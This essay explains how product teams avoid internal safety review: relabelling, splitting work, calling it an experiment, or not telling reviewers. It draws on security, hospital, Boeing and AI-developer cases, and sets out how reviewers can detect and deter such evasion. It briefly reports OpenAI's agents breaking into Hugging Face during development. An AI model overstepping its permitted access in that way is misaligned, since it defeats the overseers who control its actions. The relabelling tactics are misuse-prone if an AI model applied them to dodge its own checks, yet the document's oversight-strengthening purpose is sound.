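# How product teams avoid internal safety review, and how AI safety teams can detect and deter it

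## What a review gate is and what counts as going around it

A review gate is a check by someone outside a team that the team must pass before its work may proceed. Software companies use gates before launches, and hospitals use them before experiments on patients. AI developers use them to find out whether a new model or feature could do serious harm before customers or staff start relying on it. Review takes time and can end in rejection, so some teams go ahead without it. Describing the work so that review seems unnecessary is easier than openly refusing.

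Ben Treynor Sloss, the Google vice president who founded its site reliability engineering group, described in the introduction to Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* how developers avoid launch reviews. In a traditional software company, developers write the product, and a separate operations staff keeps it running and responds when it breaks. Developers want to ship features, but most outages follow some change to the system, so operations staff want fewer changes and protect themselves with launch reviews. A review can end up with a check for every problem that ever caused an outage, even if some of those checks are worth little. Developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips," "incremental updates" and "cherrypicks," and they divide the product so that fewer features are subject to the launch review.

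A feature flag is a switch in the software that turns a piece of code on or off without anyone installing a new version. Engineers can ship code with the flag off and turn it on weeks later. In a staged rollout, they turn a feature on for a small share of users, watch for problems, and widen the group step by step. A cherrypick is a single change that an engineer copies from the main body of code into a version already close to release or in use, typically to fix a bug without bringing in other changes.

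All of this is ordinary good engineering. Flags and staged rollouts make launches safer, because engineers can switch a faulty feature off before most users ever meet it. But they also blur the question of when a launch happens. In Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a later chapter of the same book, a launch is any new code that introduces an externally visible change to an application. Try that on a flag. On the day engineers ship the dormant code, there is new code but users see no change. On the day somebody flips the flag, users see a change but there is no new code. Read word by word, the definition catches neither day, though the two together are plainly a launch. (Nothing suggests that Google applied it so literally. It counted up to 70 launches in some weeks.)

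Sloss gives no figures and names no company, and he is arguing for Google's alternative, so he has a reason to exaggerate the old arrangement's faults. Still, Google's launch engineers report that engineers at their own company tend to sidestep processes they find too burdensome. A bigger problem with applying Sloss's account to AI is that safety reviewers are less likely to find out about an unreviewed launch. Operations staff find out when one crashes a service, but a model feature that helps somebody plan a crime may produce no signal inside the company.

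### The parts of a gate

A gate has five parts: a scope rule, a submission, a reviewer, a decision and enforcement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all five. It covers models that might contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The scope rule is the written test for which work must go through the gate. The submission is what the team hands over. At OpenAI, this is a Capabilities Report with the results of tests on the model and, if the model is dangerous enough, a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. The reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Enforcement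 is whatever stops work that has no approval. At OpenAI, it consists of a commitment not to deploy highly capable models without sufficient safeguards, a channel for any employee to report violations, and a promise to investigate and correct the violations the company learns of.

A team goes around the gate by targeting a step that comes before the reviewer, either the scope rule or the submission. A team that argues with the reviewer, or lobbies the chief executive for a softer decision, is still going through the gate. So is a team that submits a flattering report, which may be worse conduct than skipping the review but is a different problem.

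OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This is sensible, but the group can decide only the cases that reach it. The first person to judge whether a case is unclear may well be someone on the product team, who knows the most about the work and has the most to lose from a delay. Stronger enforcement fixes part of this problem. A release system that rejects anything without an approval number will stop a team that simply doesn't request a review, but it won't stop a change that the team has entered as a routine settings update.

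### What triggers review at the large AI developers

OpenAI's scope rule covers any new or updated deployment, whether or not it is called a launch, if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. This includes every frontier model meant for outside release, internal-only agents that substantially advance the capability frontier, and major changes to how customers can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it. Smaller updates count if capability jumps unexpectedly. The rule's weakness is that someone has to judge whether the chance is plausible before the required tests have run.

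During 2026 OpenAI also began to put requirements on training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new rules. Monitoring became compulsory for all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model practises tasks for rewards) where a model at or above the level of its Sol model uses tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that in September the company designated its Astra model as the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but the framework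 to codify that condition was still in progress. A separate document for California and EU law, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models deployed externally and, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight, some used only internally.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, requires stronger protections when models reach certain capability thresholds, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The policy also requires the company to publish Risk Reports on its models, with outside review planned once models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process that precedes internal deployment, the use of a model within the company that built it. In November,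 Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework called for the review of a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are under control) before the external launch of a model that reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. The company extended this review to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

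These triggers all depend on what a model can do, which is harder to rename than a launch but also harder to observe. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR, says that such policies set out when to run evaluations, for instance before deployment, during training and after deployment. Somebody inside the company has to recognise and report each of those moments.

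### What a bypass is, and what only looks like one

A bypass is work that went ahead without the review required by the scope rule, when that rule is interpreted according to its purpose. The purpose matters because a team could otherwise ship dormant code on Monday, turn it on with a feature flag on Friday, and truthfully report that it had launched nothing.

A review gate's rule should be read by its purpose rather than only its literal wording, because the people who choose the label for a piece of work also know exactly what the wording doesn't cover. It is fair to object that a team can read a rule in advance but can't know how a reviewer will interpret its purpose, and that a reviewer who may appeal to purpose can justify almost any decision. Somebody therefore has to rule on purpose before the work ships, and put the ruling in writing.

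At a hypothetical company, an assistant reads customers' email. The company's scope rule requires review of any feature that lets the assistant act on a customer's account, to catch mistakes that the customer can't undo. One team teaches the assistant to send replies by itself. The team ships the code switched off in a routine update, turns it on a week later and logs this as a settings change. This is a bypass because the assistant now sends email that nobody can unsend, and no reviewer has looked at the feature.

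Now suppose the company lets low-risk features through on a one-page form with a same-day answer, and another team uses the form for a feature that only drafts replies, which the customer then checks and sends. This is a permitted fast track. The review happened, and it was as long as the rule required. Google had something similar when its launch coordination team gave an almost trivial checklist to features that needed no new server programs and added less than 10 percent to traffic. What matters is whether the form is true. If the "draft" sends itself after ten seconds unless the customer objects, the team has bypassed the full review with the short one. (OpenAI's framework has a "fast track" too, but there the phrase means urgent handling of a risk that develops suddenly, with no lighter standard.)

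An honest mistake is a more awkward case. A third team adds a button that lets the assistant accept meeting invitations. The team's lead thinks "account" in the scope rule means login and billing details, sees nothing to ask about, and ships the button. But accepting an invitation sends a message to other people in the customer's name, so the rule covers it. The lead has made a wrong exemption. An exemption is a decision, recorded or not, that a piece of work falls outside the scope rule.

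Read strictly, the definition also covers this team, because it is based only on the work. That is sensible, since reviewers can find out what shipped but mostly can't find out what people were thinking. The invitation button therefore counts in the coverage rate, the share of in-scope work that reviewers saw, but the team should not be listed as having gone around the gate. A team should be accused of bypassing review only if it knew the rule might apply or deliberately avoided finding out. The lead who misread "account" did neither, and would presumably send the button to review on hearing of the mistake. There is more reason to suspect the team that logged a new email-sending ability as a settings change.

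An open override also leaves work unreviewed, but it is not a bypass. The invented company's chief executive might write to the reviewers, the product team and the board that automatic replies will launch on Thursday without a review, give the reasons and take responsibility. The decision may be terrible, but a person entitled to waive the requirement has waived it in front of everyone who could object. OpenAI's framework includes such a power. Leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, and the board can reverse the decision. If the chief executive had told only the product team, the launch would have been a bypass despite that authority, because the board would not have known there was a decision to reverse.

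A gate can also reduce risk without a review taking place. Suppose a team planned to build automatic sending, but decides the feature isn't worth the wait for review and ships a summary of unread mail instead. The summary can't act on anyone's account, so it falls outside both the wording and the purpose of the rule. Dropping automatic sending removed the danger as well as the need for review. That distinguishes this team from one that trims its project until the rule no longer applies but the danger remains, though the two look similar on paper and may have the same motive. A reviewer who wants to be sure should check the next few updates. If automatic sending appears there as an "improvement to summaries", the team has shipped the original project in two parts.

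Real bypasses take four main forms, and one launch can combine several. A team can rename, or relabel, the work so that the scope rule seems not to apply, while changing nothing else. It can split the work into parts that each fall below a review threshold, although the whole would not. It can call the work an experiment, a preview or an internal trial, which puts it under looser rules meant for small tests, even when thousands of people are using it. Or it can leave the work and its name unchanged and not tell the reviewers.

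## Why teams avoid review

Every route around a gate takes some effort and carries some risk that a reviewer will find out. A team that takes one anyway presumably expects the review itself to cost more. Two sums express the comparison:

R = (weeks of delay × cost per week) + (chance of a block × value of the launch)

B = effort to hide + (chance of detection × penalty)

R is the team's cost of going through review, and B is its cost of bypassing review. A team that acts only on these costs skips review when R exceeds B. The second part of each sum is an expected cost, which is the possible loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a 5 percent chance of losing $4 million counts as $200,000.

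Here is an example with made-up figures. Review takes four weeks, and each week costs the team $50,000 in lost revenue and idle staff. The launch is worth $4 million, and there is a 5 percent chance that the reviewers will block it. R is therefore $200,000 for the delay plus $200,000 for the risk of a block, or $400,000 in total. The team could avoid review by spending $20,000 of staff time writing up the launch as a series of routine updates. The reviewers catch one bypass in ten, and the penalty is equivalent to a $1 million loss for the team. B is $20,000 for the staff time plus $100,000 for the risk of being caught, or $120,000 in total. B is less than a third of R, so the team skips review.

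To change that decision through detection alone, the company has to catch 38 percent of bypasses, because $20,000 plus 38 percent of $1 million equals $400,000. Cutting the review to one week lowers R to $250,000 and the necessary detection rate to 23 percent. Even an instant review wouldn't be enough at the current detection rate, because the risk of a block alone costs $200,000, and the company can't remove that risk without making the gate pointless.

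The chance of a block also varies from launch to launch, and the team usually has some idea of it. This matters more than anything else in the example:

| Delay | Chance of a block | R | Detection rate at which B equals R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 5% | $400,000 | 38% |
| 1 week | 5% | $250,000 | 23% |
| None | 5% | $200,000 | 18% |
| 4 weeks | 20% | $1,000,000 | 98% |
| 4 weeks | 25% | $1,200,000 | None (it would have to be 118%) |

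A team that sees a 25 percent chance of a block is better off skipping review, even if it is certain to get caught. So teams have the most reason to avoid review for the launches most likely to fail it. Even if review covers 90 percent of launches, the other 10 percent could contain most of the danger. The company can weaken this effect by withdrawing any launch it catches skipping review, since the penalty then grows with the value of the launch. But a bigger penalty also gives the team more reason to hide the launch well.

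Team leads almost always guess at these quantities rather than calculate them, and a lead who has never heard of anyone getting caught will guess a detection rate near zero, whatever the true rate is. Neither sum includes the harm that the launch might do to customers or strangers. That harm affects the decision only if the team cares about it, as most people do to some degree, or if the penalty reflects it.

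### Evidence from staff who work around security rules

Information security is a fair test of the model because its rules slow people down, and people can often break them without being noticed. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with employees of one large multinational. The employees worked in Britain and the United States, in roles including customer service, finance and network maintenance.

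Most of the complaints were about time. Forty-seven people said that following the security rules made their main work slower. Thirty-eight said that slow IT support sometimes forced them to find their own solutions, and 13 of the interviewees described colleagues sharing accounts because access took so long to arrange. One talked about a new team member who got access to the systems after about four months, when he was about to leave, and who had used other people's logins until then. Fifty-three people said that a security mechanism had blocked a task outright, and 43 said that they had responded with practices outside the official policy. (Many people made several of these complaints, so the numbers overlap.)

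One of those practices is a small-scale form of relabelling, which anyone who runs a launch review will recognise. The company's filters blocked certain types of incoming file, so an employee learned from colleagues to ask the sender to change the file's extension, the letters at the end of its name that indicate its type. The document then got through.

These employees cared about security. All 118 understood that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. When the official rules seemed unworkable, many devised their own ways to protect information, which Kirlappos and colleagues call shadow security. One employee without an encrypted memory stick copied files to an ordinary one and deleted them after the transfer. Deleting them gave some protection, but a thief with the right software can often recover deleted files.

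Something similar could easily happen at an AI developer. A product team that skips the safety review might spend an afternoon trying to make its new feature misbehave, find nothing alarming and sincerely believe it has done the important part of the review. An investigator should ask about such tests, because they show which parts of the official review the team considers worthwhile and may show what the team doesn't know how to look for.

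The researchers also concluded that line managers were complicit in these workarounds because they, too, put productivity first. This is plausible, but the paper mentions only three managers among the interviewees, so the conclusion depends largely on what subordinates said. All three managers said they had received no security training, though 57 participants said they learned about security through discussions with their manager or colleagues.

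The counts are not reliable estimates of rates. The company invited staff through its newsletter, interviewed the first people to respond and paid them the equivalent of $40 each. People with a grievance about IT may well have volunteered sooner, which would have raised the counts. The interviewers did not press anyone to confess, which probably lowered them. More seriously, people who explain their own rule-breaking have a motive to blame the rule. "The encrypted stick was too slow" is more comfortable to tell a researcher than "I couldn't be bothered", and it also fits the cost model better.

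*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) combined 126 interviews at an energy company with a survey of 1,256 employees, which avoids some of these difficulties. The 2014 paper reanalysed essentially the same interviews, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence, but the survey is new. Staff considered a scenario in which a group had a deadline coming up and some members couldn't open a large batch of restricted files. Correcting the permissions would take about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6 percent, was to email the whole archive to the group's mailing list. The same people rated this option 4 out of 5 for severity as a breach of policy.

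The survey offered only four courses of action, all of them against policy, so that figure cannot show how many people would have waited the week. If people had picked at random, each option would have received 25 percent. The more informative result is that people favoured an option they themselves rated as a serious breach. In their written comments, most respondents described the consequences of missing the deadline (R in the model) as certain and severe, and the security risk (B) as only a possibility.

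B was also small, because the employers seldom punished anyone. Kirlappos and colleagues mention another company that publicly declared any breach of its main security rules to be grounds for instant dismissal. Enforcing this would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month, so the threat wasn't credible, and staff presumably knew it. The interviews suggest that people also felt reassured because they had done the same thing many times and nothing bad had happened.

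The findings are probably not limited to one employer. *"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization*, a 2015 follow-up, found more such practices in a different organisation. Kirlappos's 2016 doctoral thesis on the subject drew on 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses from two large organisations. But the same small group of researchers did much of this work, and it would be more convincing if others had got the same results with different methods.

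### The compliance budget

In the model so far, a week of delay is equally burdensome whether it is the company's first demand on a team that month or its tenth. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) gives a reason to doubt this. It draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and to the organisation, as the model would predict, but their willingness to comply was also limited. The paper compares this willingness to a financial budget that managers can spend well or waste.

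*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides presenting the idea, adds that the effort accumulates across tasks, and that perceived effort matters more than measurable effort. After somebody has entered six passwords, a 30-second encryption step may finally annoy them into emailing the file unprotected.

For a launch review, this means that R depends on the company's other gates. A product team may already have been through privacy, security, legal and accessibility reviews by the time it reaches the safety form. Even if the safety review is quick and reasonable, the team might avoid it because the earlier reviews have used up its patience. The safety reviewers would not discover this by looking only at their own turnaround times.

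Seventeen interviews can suggest that a limit exists but not where it is. The budget is also a metaphor, and it would be a mistake to plan reviews as if each team could tolerate a fixed number of forms, because some people will put up with a lot of paperwork for a purpose they believe in. It still makes sense for someone at the company to add up everything the gates demand of a team, since no single group of reviewers has a reason to do it.

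### Unapproved technology and unapproved AI

Research on shadow IT, the technology that staff use without the IT department's approval, covers many more organisations. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 academic works published between 2000 and 2018. The most common explanations for shadow IT were shortcomings in the official systems and poor alignment between the IT department and the rest of the business, each of which appeared in 41 percent of the works. Employees' own motivation and the behaviour of their peers appeared in 30 percent, and a slow IT department in 21 percent. One complaint about poor alignment was that IT departments demanded extensive documentation even for small pilot projects.

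These percentages show how often researchers discussed a cause, not how common it is. Most of the works were qualitative, and many were not empirical. The review also cites a study by Haag and colleagues in which people who used shadow systems found the mandatory system just as useful as non-users did. If that holds more widely, some staff would avoid even a good official route, so improving it would not fully fix the problem.

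Generative AI has made this kind of rule-breaking far easier, because an employee needs only a browser. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of Melbourne Business School led with the consultancy KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 44 percent of the employees surveyed admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used it. The violations included uploading sensitive company information to public tools.

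Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* adds that only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, slightly fewer than admitted breaking a policy. Presumably many of those who admitted this had more general rules in mind, such as those on confidential data, or were guessing at what their employer would forbid. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so it has an interest in numbers that worry executives, although academics led the research.

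Banning generative AI tools may not help much. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,005 family doctors in the United Kingdom, 25 percent of whom used generative AI in their clinical work. Use was higher among doctors whose employers had encouraged it, but also among the 35 who said that their employer had prohibited it. This doesn't establish that the bans backfired, because the group is tiny, an employer may issue a ban because staff are already using the tools, and doctors who use them have more reason to remember a ban. Still, if the bans had worked well, use should have been lower in that group.

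Swedish physicians who used unapproved AI tools were mostly making up for approved tools that were missing or hard to get, according to *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026). The study used written answers from 357 physicians who used AI at work, collected between December 2023 and January 2024. The researchers hadn't set out to study unapproved tools, but while sorting the answers they noticed that physicians openly described using ChatGPT, which nobody had approved for clinical use, to suggest diagnoses or to turn radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. In a commentary on the study, *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, Rader and Brownstein (2026) write that physicians are adopting these tools faster than health systems can evaluate them.

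But some of the physicians were simply curious, and several had written their own tools to see what the technology could do. Curiosity is hard to fit into R or B, and it is common among people who work at AI companies.

The same rule can also burden some people more than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, a 2025 interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, describes people whose employers had banned generative AI completely. One of them had to press a long series of buttons to find a chat message during a meeting while everybody waited. Three participants used AI anyway, but only on their personal laptops. They hid this to keep up with their colleagues, and a rule that was a small nuisance to others could have threatened their jobs.

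All this evidence is about individuals, so it applies only partly to product teams. An employee can paste a document into a chatbot alone, in seconds, and leave little trace. A launch is harder to hide because it usually involves many people, any of whom might report it, and leaves records in code, release logs and marketing plans. But a team has far more to gain than someone who wants to write a letter faster, and its members can reassure each other that what they are doing is normal.

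### What the cost model leaves out

A team that doesn't know a rule applies never compares R with B. Klotz and colleagues cite a study by Dittes and colleagues in which 80 percent of the employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so. Heavier penalties or faster approval would not have prevented those violations. The team lead who misread "account" also didn't know the rule applied, and one sentence would have corrected the error. Ignorance is therefore the easiest cause to fix, provided that somebody notices it.

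Habit works differently, because the person may once have known the rule. A team that has shipped three harmless updates without review probably won't reconsider whether the fourth needs it, even if the fourth is much riskier. New members copy what they see, like the employee who learned to rename blocked files. But 20 of the 118 people in the 2014 study said that colleagues made them behave more securely, and one worked with somebody who turned people's screens upside down if they left their computers unlocked.

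Managers probably have more influence than peers, since they decide what counts as good work. Some managers in the 2013 study considered it acceptable for new project members to log in with someone else's account until their own access came through. In the study of blind and low-vision professionals, one participant who sometimes supervised other employees had ignored forbidden AI use, and planned to keep doing so as long as people used it responsibly and their work improved. If a director praises an unreviewed launch for its speed, the product team will learn more from that than from any policy document. This could enter the model as a lower expected penalty, but that would leave out the possibility that the team stops thinking of the review as a real requirement.

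Expert staff may also trust their own judgement over the reviewers'. The sociologist Susan Silbey, who studied how laboratory scientists deal with safety rules, told MIT Sloan that these scientists have high status and a lot of autonomy, don't necessarily see much of the compliance staff, and "substitute their own judgements." Where no regulation covered a hazard, the scientists made local rules and expected others to follow them. AI researchers are more like these scientists than like the customer service staff in the security studies. They may understand a model much better than its reviewer does, and they will sometimes be right that a particular check is worthless, but they are also judging their own work.

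Employees who feel unfairly treated also tend to behave somewhat worse at work. *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance*, a study of personality and misconduct at work, cites earlier research on counterproductive behaviour, a broad category of conduct that harms an employer or colleagues. On average, this behaviour had a correlation of −0.22 with the perceived fairness of procedures and −0.28 with the perceived fairness of outcomes. Perceived fairness therefore accounted for only about 5 to 8 percent of the differences in behaviour. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who has broken the rules has a reason to decide that the rules were unfair.

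*Perceived overall injustice and organizational deviance*, a study that proposes anger as the link between the two, argues that employees quickly form an overall impression of fairness from whatever information they have. That seems right for launch reviews. Few product teams will study the reviewers' record, but they will hear if one launch waits six weeks for a one-line rejection while a favourite project of the chief executive is approved in two days. A team that hears this story may feel entitled to skip review even when it would take little time or effort. None of these correlations comes from launch reviews, though, so we don't know how large the effect is there.

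Outsiders tend to overlook most of these causes. Ophoff and Renaud (2021), in *Revealing the Cyber Security Non-Compliance "Attribution Gulf"*, collected 26 explanations for security violations from the research literature, including workload, peers, habit and the compliance budget, and asked 40 members of the public to rank them. The participants mostly blamed the individual's failings or ignorance. The largest group with a shared view ranked dishonesty and habit highest, and rejected the idea that the rules were too difficult to follow. Forty people recruited online can't represent the public, and the method isn't meant to measure how common an opinion is. But a safety reviewer who discovers a bypass is likely to blame the people involved too, and then recommend training or discipline for a team that skipped review because the queue was five weeks long.

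The company's records can help reviewers work out why a team skipped review. Teams trying to save time will probably skip it most often before deadlines and in the months when the queue is longest. Teams that don't know the rule will probably be mainly new teams or teams doing unfamiliar kinds of work, and most should start submitting once somebody explains it. If a team submitted every launch until a rejection it considered unfair, and has submitted nothing since, the reviewers should probably start by explaining the rejection.

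## Recognising a launch renamed so that review does not apply

Relabelling a launch is probably the easiest way to avoid review, because the team only has to change a description. Suppose a company requires review of every "new model", and its release form has a menu that offers "new model" and "update". The software notifies the safety reviewers only if the engineer filling in the form picks "new model". If the engineer picks "update" instead, the release goes ahead, and the reviewers see at most one line in a weekly list.

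Suppose the team has trained last month's model for six more weeks on chemistry. The term "new model" is loose enough to include or exclude the result. The team decides which, because it fills in the form, and it will have to wait for the review if it calls the model new. The reviewers could overrule it, but only if something in the team's one-line answer prompts them to look at the model.

In the cost model, renaming a launch takes a few seconds with a menu, and the chance of detection is low because nothing looks wrong. The likely penalty is also smaller, because a team caught with a debatable label can say it understood the rule differently, which may be true. Words like "minor", "internal" and "experimental" cause the same problem.

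### What doctors wrote when antibiotics needed approval

The closest thing to an experiment on relabelling comes from hospitals. Many require doctors to get approval before prescribing certain antibiotics, because overuse encourages resistant bacteria and some of the drugs are expensive. The approver often relies on the doctor's description of the patient.

In May 1998, the rate of nosocomial (hospital-acquired) infections at the University of Virginia Hospital abruptly rose by 30 percent and stayed at that level, which looked like an outbreak. *A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections* (Calfee, Brooks and colleagues, 2003) compared the 16 months before that date with the eight months after it and found no true outbreak. The extra infections affected all four of the major body sites that the hospital tracked, which would be odd for a single source of contamination. But they began in the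 same month as a new antibiotic management programme, and in the same adult medical and surgical units where the programme controlled prescriptions. Antibiotic use didn't change significantly until months later.

The paperwork had changed, because doctors now had to document an infection to justify the drugs, as Calfee explained in Hospital Infection Control's *Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo-outbreak* (2000). A doctor who might previously have treated a feverish patient without writing "pneumonia" in the notes now gave the same treatment and recorded the diagnosis. Reported infections with no identified pathogen roughly doubled.

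The 30 percent figure overstates the effect. The rate rose from 11 to 14.3 infections per 1,000 patient days, but Calfee attributed about half of that rise to a drop in patient days, because the hospital was admitting fewer patients for shorter stays. The number of recorded infections rose from 146 to 171 a month, or 17 percent. Some of the additional 25 were presumably real infections that doctors hadn't bothered to name before.

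This is good evidence because the rule started on a known date and the change appeared where the rule applied. But it comes from one hospital, and nobody assigned units to the programme at random. The case also differs from a product launch in that the doctors sought approval with a description that would pass, whereas a team that relabels its launch wants to avoid review altogether. In both cases, the person who wants a particular outcome writes the description, and the description changes once the outcome depends on it. If the number of releases logged as "updates" jumps in the month that review of "new models" begins, the reviewers should read some of those updates.

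Descriptions can also be factually wrong. Linkin, Paris and colleagues, in *Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (2006), compared what doctors told the approval staff at one medical centre with the patients' medical records. In 39 percent of calls (95 percent confidence interval 31 to 48 percent), at least one type of information was inaccurate in a way that mattered clinically. The odds of an inaccuracy were about twice as high when the call came from a surgical service. They were also about twice as high when a doctor training in infectious diseases took the call as when a pharmacist did, perhaps because the pharmacists asked more precise questions.

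These errors were associated with bad decisions. In *Effect of Communication Errors During Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Fishman and colleagues, 2007), experts read case summaries drawn from the records behind 200 calls and judged the approval staff's advice. In the 163 cases where the experts agreed with each other, the odds of inappropriate advice were 2.2 times as high if the caller had given inaccurate information, and 7.5 times as high if the inaccuracy concerned microbiology, such as which bacteria the laboratory had found. The experts' most common objection was that the patient didn't need the treatment at all.

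Neither study measured intent, so a tired doctor who misremembers a test result would count the same as one who invents it. Knowing how often the errors favoured approval would help separate the two. But a reviewer who relies on a wrong description will be misled whether or not the error was deliberate. Checking the patient's record, or the model itself, guards against both mistakes and deception.

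### Whether evasion cancels the benefit

Research suggests that an approval rule can still improve prescribing when doctors adjust their diagnoses and two calls in five contain an error. *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Davey and colleagues, covered 221 studies of attempts to improve prescribing, 58 of them randomised trials. In 29 of the trials, with 23,394 participants, the share of patients whose treatment followed the hospital's policy rose from 43 to 58 percent. In 14 trials, courses of antibiotics shortened from 11 days to about nine. The risk of death was 11 percent both with and without the interventions.

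Most of the trials behind the 43-to-58 figure tested advice and feedback, which Davey and colleagues call enablement, so the figure is not an estimate of a gate's effect. The evidence on restriction (rules that limit what doctors can prescribe) comes from a broader comparison that included many studies tracking prescriptions before and after a change. Restriction was associated with better compliance independently of enablement, and it worked better when hospitals combined it with enablement. Davey and colleagues had high certainty in both findings.

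The studies measured what happened under real rules with real doctors, so their results already include the effects of any evasion in those hospitals. But relabelling can inflate measured compliance. If an auditor judges a prescription against the diagnosis in the notes, a doctor who writes "pneumonia" more readily will appear to follow the policy more often. Relabelling can't shorten a course of antibiotics, so the finding on duration is more reassuring. Even in Virginia, Calfee said the programme was lowering costs and reducing the pressure towards resistance, and the hospital had no plans to change it.

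One randomised trial and six other studies raised concerns that restriction delayed treatment and damaged communication and trust between infection specialists and ward doctors. Cochrane rated this evidence as low certainty and asked for more research. The concern still matters for safety review, because a team that has stopped trusting its reviewers will probably tell them less.

In hospitals, evasion seems to reduce the benefit of a gate without eliminating it, but this applies only partly to AI developers. An antibiotic programme's benefit is spread over thousands of prescriptions, so if doctors evade it in a tenth of cases, it may lose roughly a tenth of its value. Most of a safety gate's value might come from two or three dangerous launches, which are also the ones a team has most reason to relabel, so the same rate of evasion could remove nearly all of the protection.

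### Boeing's description of MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX was an updated version of an older airliner, with larger engines mounted further forward and higher up. This made the nose tend to rise too far in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft already had a system, Speed Trim, that moved the stabiliser automatically.

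In May 2013, a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reproduces their records. An entry in Boeing's compliance database included the complaint that "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" and a proposal to look into dropping the name MCAS. The group decided to keep using the name internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. According to the minutes, there might be "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that it was a new function. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to the plan.

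The FAA would probably have scrutinised a new function more closely. A joint review by several aviation authorities concluded that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, it would likely have required an issue paper, a document that examines a particular feature of an aircraft. The paper would likely have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The certification of the 737 MAX produced 88 issue papers, none specifically about MCAS.

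It could also have meant more training for pilots. Boeing had designed the aircraft so that pilots of the previous 737 would need no more than 16 hours of instruction and no training in a full flight simulator. CBS News reported that simulator training could have cost the company up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone.

In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two 737 MAX aircraft. Both crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

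The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing disputes their interpretation. In a September 2020 letter, the company said that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it "new". The committee staff accepted that Boeing provided this information and that MCAS was technically part of the Speed Trim system, but they objected to Boeing's emphasis. According to the joint review, Boeing gave the information in fragments to disconnected groups, so nobody at the FAA could easily see what the system would do.

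A true description can therefore still be relabelling, if people choose it to avoid review. The 2013 minutes are unusual because they record the motive, which reviewers rarely see. We also can't be sure that using the other label would have saved anyone. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, so its own employees might have done much of any extra review.

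The label also stayed in use after the design changed. On the morning of March 30, 2016, the heads of the 737 MAX programme approved a change that let MCAS activate at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the change, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did. The FAA's information about the software was out of date, and this could have happened without anyone deceiving it. The same can happen when a product team gets an exemption in March and launches something more powerful in June.

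### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

How an AI developer classifies a model can affect what safety documentation it publishes. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without the system card, or safety report, that usually accompanies its models. A company spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get its own system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

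Critics could point to OpenAI's own launch announcement, in which it reported that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by its predecessor GPT-4o 80 percent of the time. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *GPT-4.1* (2025) that the new models also scored higher than GPT-4o and the more recent GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks.

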